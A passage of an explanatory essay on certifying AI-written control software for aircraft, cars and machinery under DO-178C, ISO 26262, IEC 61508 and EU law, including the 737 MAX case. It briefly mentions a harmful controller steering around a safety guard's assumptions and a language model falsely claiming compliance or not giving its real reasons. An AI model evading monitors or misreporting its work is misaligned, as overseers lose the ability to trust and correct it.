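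A guard is useful even against a controller written to cause harm, as long as the controller cannot tamper with the guard. But the controller might steer the plant into conditions where the guard's model is wrong, such as a wet road.

### What people can still oversee

A guard is best at preserving people's ability to notice trouble during operation. It detects when the plant approaches a limit, but only if it monitors that limit, and it can record each intervention for people to examine.

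People who cannot read a controller's code can still list what the system must never do, and the list is often short enough to read and dispute. But a safety switch that enforces this list does not specify what the controller should do the rest of the time.

The people overseeing the system can refuse to release it until engineers have verified the safety switch and worked out what it covers. The verification is good evidence about the worst the controller can do within that coverage, but not that the controller does its job well.

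The guard makes the controller easier to change, as it did on the X-62A, because it still limits the new version. But people may have no idea what else the change has altered within those limits. If the plant changes, for example because the car has to carry a heavier load, engineers must recalculate the stopping distance and verify the guard again.

A guard does little to help people explain why a controller failed. Its log might record that the car came within 47 metres of an obstacle and that the guard braked, but not why the controller was driving towards the obstacle. A failure of the guard itself is easier to investigate, because investigators can check its few assumptions, such as how quickly the brakes respond, against the recorded data.

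## What certification rules and product law require when nobody reads the code

An engineer who replaces reading the code with a proof or a guard still has to convince an authority that the replacement is good enough. Certification is an authority's formal approval of a product, based on evidence about how it was built and checked. As of December 2026, none of the main safety standards for aircraft, cars and factories flatly requires a person to read every line of code, though they were mostly written on the assumption that somebody would.

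### What DO-178C asks of people

Under DO-178C, the guidance for aircraft software, a company first has to write plans. Umer lists five, covering certification, development, verification, version control and quality assurance. In the certification plan, the company tells the authority which safety level the software has and how it intends to meet the objectives for that level. A company that wants an AI agent to write level A code therefore has to explain at the start how it will check the agent's work.

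The objectives for source code require it to match the detailed requirements and the design, follow a coding standard, and contain no errors such as overflows. The company can show this by review or by analysis. A review is a person's judgement, usually guided by a checklist, while an analysis is a repeatable examination, often done with a tool. Tracing the requirements to the code shows that none were missed, and tracing the code back to the requirements shows that no code was added without one.

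At level A, 30 of the 71 objectives also require independence, compared with 18 of 69 at level B and 5 of 62 at level C. Verification is independent when it is done by someone other than the developer, or by a tool in that person's place. This definition is older than AI agents and fits them badly. If an engineer asks an agent for a function and then reviews the result, she did not write the code, but she chose the instructions and may misread the requirement in the same way as the agent. It would be safer to count her as the developer. A second agent could count as the tool, but a tool whose output replaces a person's work must be qualified under DO-330, which would be difficult for a language model.

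### What a proof can replace

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, sets out when a company can use proofs as evidence. The notation must have an exact mathematical meaning, and the company must justify every assumption and show that the method never classifies a property as true when it may be false. Proofs can then replace many reviews and some tests. Airbus replaced some tests of individual functions with proofs on the A380 before DO-333 existed.

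A proof doesn't run the code, so test coverage means nothing for it. The company has to show instead that:

- the proofs cover each requirement completely;
- the requirements specify an output for every possible input;
- data flows only where the design intends;
- the program contains no code that serves no requirement.

The second condition would catch a specification that omits commands above 100, but it would miss the error in the throttle function's specification, because that specification does give an output for a command of 4,000, even though the output is wrong.

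The company still has to test the finished program on the type of computer it will run on, because a proof about source code cannot reveal a mistake in the model of the hardware. If the proof is about source code, the company also has to show that the compiler preserved the proven property.

### A level A function written by an agent

Suppose an AI agent writes the function that passes the position of a pilot's thrust lever to an airliner's engines. Safety engineers have rated a wrong command as catastrophic, so the function is level A. They require the engines to follow the lever between 0 and 100, and a broken lever sensor must never increase thrust. From this the agent derives three detailed requirements:

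- The command stays between 0 and 100.
- It changes by at most 5 points per cycle.
- A sensor reading below −10 or above 110 means that the sensor has failed, and the command then stays where it was.

| What the company has to show | What a proof, tool or test can settle | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The detailed requirements satisfy the engineers' requirements | A proof, if both are in formal notation | Whether the formal version means what the engineers meant |
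| The code meets the detailed requirements | A proof for all inputs and any number of cycles | Whether the contracts state those requirements |
| Requirements and code trace to each other | A tool finds missing links | Whether the links are true, where no proof covers them |
| The code has no overflows and finishes on time | A proof, plus a timing analysis for the real processor | Whether the timing analysis describes that processor correctly |
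| The program copes with abnormal inputs on the real computer | Tests | Which abnormal inputs could occur |
| The tests exercise every condition | A tool measures it; readings of 50, −20 and 120 are enough for the sensor check | Whether code that never ran has a reason to exist |
| The agent's own additions are safe | Very little | Whether each addition suits the aircraft |

The agent added the limit of 5 points, the thresholds of −10 and 110, and the decision to hold the last command. DO-178C calls such additions derived requirements because they do not follow directly from the requirements above them. The company has to record why each one exists and pass the requirement to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole aircraft.

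Holding the last command is less cautious than it sounds. If the sensor fails at 90 just before touchdown and the pilot pulls the lever back, the engines stay at 90 on the runway, even though the function meets every requirement, including the one about never increasing thrust, and every proof succeeds. An expert also has to judge whether the limit of 5 points per cycle lets thrust fall fast enough for a rejected take-off. At ten cycles a second, thrust takes two seconds to fall from 100 to 0.

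If the authority accepts its proofs and tools, a company could therefore meet nearly all the objectives for the code without anyone reading it. People would still have to read the three detailed requirements, and would need to know about landings to object to the third.

### What aviation authorities say about AI as a developer

Regulators distinguish between AI that runs on board an aircraft and AI that helps people build one, and most of their work so far concerns the first kind. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), presented a draft standard for machine-learned components. Engineers cannot trace the design of these components to their purpose. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), slides from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, gives the end of 2026 as the standard's planned publication date. Ordinary software stays under DO-178C.

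The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed AI rules, for systems that assist or cooperate with people, in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency had not yet responded to the public comments by September 2026, and that a second proposal will adapt the rules to each area of aviation. In June 2026, the agency extended its technical guidance to operations with no person present (EASA, 2026). *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* (Waller) treats AI tools as a separate part of the agency's plans.

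In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) gave the clearest European statement about such tools, writing that those "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification". If people rely on the output without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. This resembles the existing rule for code generators, and it gives a company that uses AI agents a reason to invest in checking their output. But proofs that show only that a program has no run-time errors, like most of those at secunet, would fall far short of full verification.

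The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from July 2024, holds companies responsible for their products and for the evidence of compliance, "regardless of how those artifacts are created". The agency planned a policy statement asking applicants to disclose when they use AI in their systems or to write documents, and to discuss it early. It also gave high priority to research on language models for software development, testing and traceability. It thought these tools might do such work more reliably than people, but warned that the models can invent material.

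Neither position forbids AI-written flight code or makes it easier to approve. *BWB and AI* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy JDA Solutions about an aircraft designed with AI, notes that FAA staff have no rule or advisory circular for assessing such a design. The consultancy expects the FAA to hold the design data to existing safety requirements.

### Cars and factories

ISO 26262, the road vehicle standard, grades its methods by how strongly it recommends them. For checking software units, it highly recommends inspection by people from ASIL B upwards. It merely recommends formal verification, and only for ASIL C and D. A company can choose a different combination of methods if it gives a rationale, so it could replace inspection with formal verification.

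The standard also requires the company to assess whether a fault in each development tool could put an error into the product, and how likely the company would be to notice. An AI agent that writes brake software can introduce errors, but if later checks would almost certainly catch them, the agent needs no qualification. The company then has to defend the checks instead of the agent, much as under EASA's approach.

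IEC 61508, the general industrial standard for functional safety, requires companies to show that the people responsible for safety are competent. At SIL 4, its highest safety integrity level, an independent organisation should carry out the final safety assessment. Both requirements apply regardless of who or what wrote the code, but a competent assessor has to be able to question someone about it.

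Standards committees are now working on AI. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. ISO/IEC 22440, still a draft, covers AI and functional safety in general and, according to ELISA, has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. That appendix may become the first detailed international guidance for factories that want to use coding agents on safety functions.

### Do the standards need an author who can explain?

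Safety engineers disagree about whether AI-written code can meet the existing standards. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2025) gives "no" as the quick answer for DO-178C, ISO 26262 and IEC 61508. Part 3 of IEC 61508 has more than 50 documentation requirements for code. He writes that a language model might output a claim to have fulfilled them all, but no person would take it seriously. As far as he knows, none of the regulatory regimes built on these standards provides for code generated by a language model.

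The opposing view is that the standards are about evidence, regardless of who or what produced the code. This fits the FAA's rule that companies are responsible for their evidence however they created it. An engineer quoted in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* says more broadly, "We verify each feature by its behavior and its effect on system safety". He was talking about onboard neural networks, but the argument is stronger for ordinary code, which people can at least test and prove line by line.

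A company could show compliance with proofs, test results and reviewed requirements, which its staff could defend. It would not have to submit the model's own claim of compliance, which Ladkin rightly considers weak evidence. The standards make no provision for AI authors, but that doesn't mean they exclude them.

In its roadmap, the FAA says conventional aviation assurance assumes "a designer can explain every aspect of the system design". The FAA wrote this about machine-learned systems, but code written by an agent can also lack a designer who can explain it fully. Nobody needs an explanation to check that the thrust command stays between 0 and 100. But DO-178C calls for a reason for the decision to hold the last command, and a model may not give the real reason.

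Existing standards therefore seem adequate for judging whether code meets its requirements, but weaker where they rely on an author's reasons. A company could close much of this gap by making an engineer adopt each derived requirement as her own and defend it, but only if she is free to reject some. In *Culture Clashes*, Thomas and Wagner (2026) warn that engineers using language models on safety-critical systems can rely on them too much or reject them without good reason. They propose sorting uses by how independently the model acts, how much harm an error could do, and how easily people can observe the result. By that test, an agent's derived requirements deserve more attention than its code, because an error in them can be just as harmful and a proof that the code meets them will not expose it.

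### The 737 MAX: correct code, wrong requirements

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight control function called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had added MCAS to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s when the wing meets the air at a steep angle. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors for that angle. Indonesian investigators found that this sensor was wrong by 21 degrees on the first flight that crashed.

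The software largely did what its requirements specified. When the measured angle was too steep, it tilted the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds. If the pilots countered this with the switches on their control wheels, it started again five seconds after they let go. A reviewer who compared the code with these requirements would have found little to object to, and a proof that the code met them would have succeeded.

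The mistakes were in the safety assessment. The NTSB reported in 2019 that Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it. Boeing had tested this in a simulator, but without the other alarms that a faulty sensor sets off. Certification rules allow a single failure to have major effects but not catastrophic ones, so the rating let Boeing rely on one sensor.

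Late in development, Boeing also raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. An international panel of aviation authorities found that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that had little contact with each other, so officials struggled to see what the function could do. Raising such a limit may mean changing a single number in the code. An AI agent trying to improve an aircraft's handling could do that in seconds, and the code would pass a check against the updated requirement. Whether a person or an AI makes the change, the people who rated the hazard have to review it.

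After the second crash, the FAA took over the final safety checks on each new 737 MAX. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reports that the agency decided in July 2026 to return the checks to Boeing, after the two had alternated weeks doing them for months and reached similar findings. These checks show that a finished aircraft is fit to fly, but they would not have revealed that the approved design relied on one sensor.

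Assumptions about pilots still matter in such decisions. In October 2026, federal safety experts judged that a fault in the 737 MAX's navigation software posed no risk, partly because pilots keep full control of the aircraft (Brooks, 2026, *FAA Finds No Risk with 737 MAX Software*). Their judgment may well be right for a navigation fault, but nobody could confirm it by reading the code.

### European law

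Three EU laws bear on machine-written control software, and each asks for something different.

**The AI Act** regulates AI systems according to risk. Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, avoid trusting it automatically, override its output and stop it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. They will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will apply to other high-risk systems in 2028, when the Act takes full effect, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

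Article 14 probably does not cover most of the control software that AI agents write. The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its inputs how to produce outputs, and a throttle function with three fixed rules does not infer anything. The definition concerns how software works, and fixed rules work the same way whoever wrote them. A lawyer might still argue that the Act applies, because an introductory passage excludes systems whose rules were defined by people alone, and that exclusion would not cover an agent's code. A neural network that steers a machine does infer its outputs, so Article 14 is more likely to cover it. For aircraft and cars, the Act leaves most requirements to the rules of each sector, which is why EASA is writing its own.

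**The Machinery Regulation** replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027 and applies to control software whether or not AI wrote it. Faults in a control system's hardware or logic must not lead to hazardous situations. The machine must keep a record of safety software versions installed after its sale, for five years after each installation. Authorities can also demand the source code or the programming logic of safety-related software if they need it to check compliance. A manufacturer whose engineers work from diagrams could supply those as the programming logic, but one that has only unread code will have to hand over code that its own staff cannot explain.

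An outside body has to assess safety components that use machine learning and change their own behaviour. Manufacturers can assess most other machines themselves. A company could therefore legally sell a conveyor with AI-written control code after assessing it in-house, as long as the machine meets the safety requirements. The amended AI Act also applies differently to machines that contain AI, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) covers them in a separate section.

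The Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect even if the manufacturer was not careless, so a company cannot defend itself by showing that nobody reads code any more. It can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defence fails if a careful reader or a solver could have found the defect, whether or not the company looked for it.

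Claimants also get help with evidence. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose the evidence it has, and can presume a defect if it refuses. When technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely. In the Toyota trial, experts spent about 18 months on the code before they could testify. A European claimant facing code that nobody understands might need less expert work, because the manufacturer would have to rebut the presumption, which would be hard without an explanation of the code. Manufacturers would then have legal as well as safety reasons to keep proofs, test records and logs from a run-time monitor.

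### What happens to the assessors

These rules all depend on somebody having time to examine the evidence. Suppose an assessor spends 40 hours on each new version of a controller. Four versions a year take 160 hours, but a new version every week takes 2,080, more than one full-time assessor works in a year. Umer found a milder form of this problem without AI, in an aerospace team that switched to short development cycles. The team needed much less effort per requirement overall but more for verification, because it had to repeat the checks in every cycle.

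AI4SDV, a European project with more than 50 member organisations, expects AI to support up to 80% of the engineering tasks for car software in the long term. In idw's *Fraunhofer IESE Brings Safety Engineering to Trustworthy AI-Assisted Development of Software-Defined Vehicles* (2026), Jan Reich of the research institute Fraunhofer IESE says faster development is of little use if the safety case (the argument and evidence that a product is safe enough) takes months to catch up. The institute is studying how AI could help write and update safety cases, and how engineers could review and correct the results.

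Assessors can also check samples, as they often do already. Suppose an agent produces 10,000 links between requirements and code, and 100 of them are false. An assessor who checks 100 links at random has a 36% chance of finding no false ones. She would do better to check the links that matter most for safety, but she has to understand the system to choose them.

Authorities are beginning to use AI too. Evans reports in *When the AI on Your Drone Waiver Application Meets the AI Reviewing* that companies use AI to write applications for exemptions and FAA staff already use it to help assess them. The FAA hopes that a language model may one day read all the material about an aircraft and point out gaps, which no single person can do. A model that searches for contradictions could have helped with MCAS, where the relevant facts were scattered among several groups. It would help much less if the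 applicant's model had left the same hazard out of every document, because there would be no contradiction to find.
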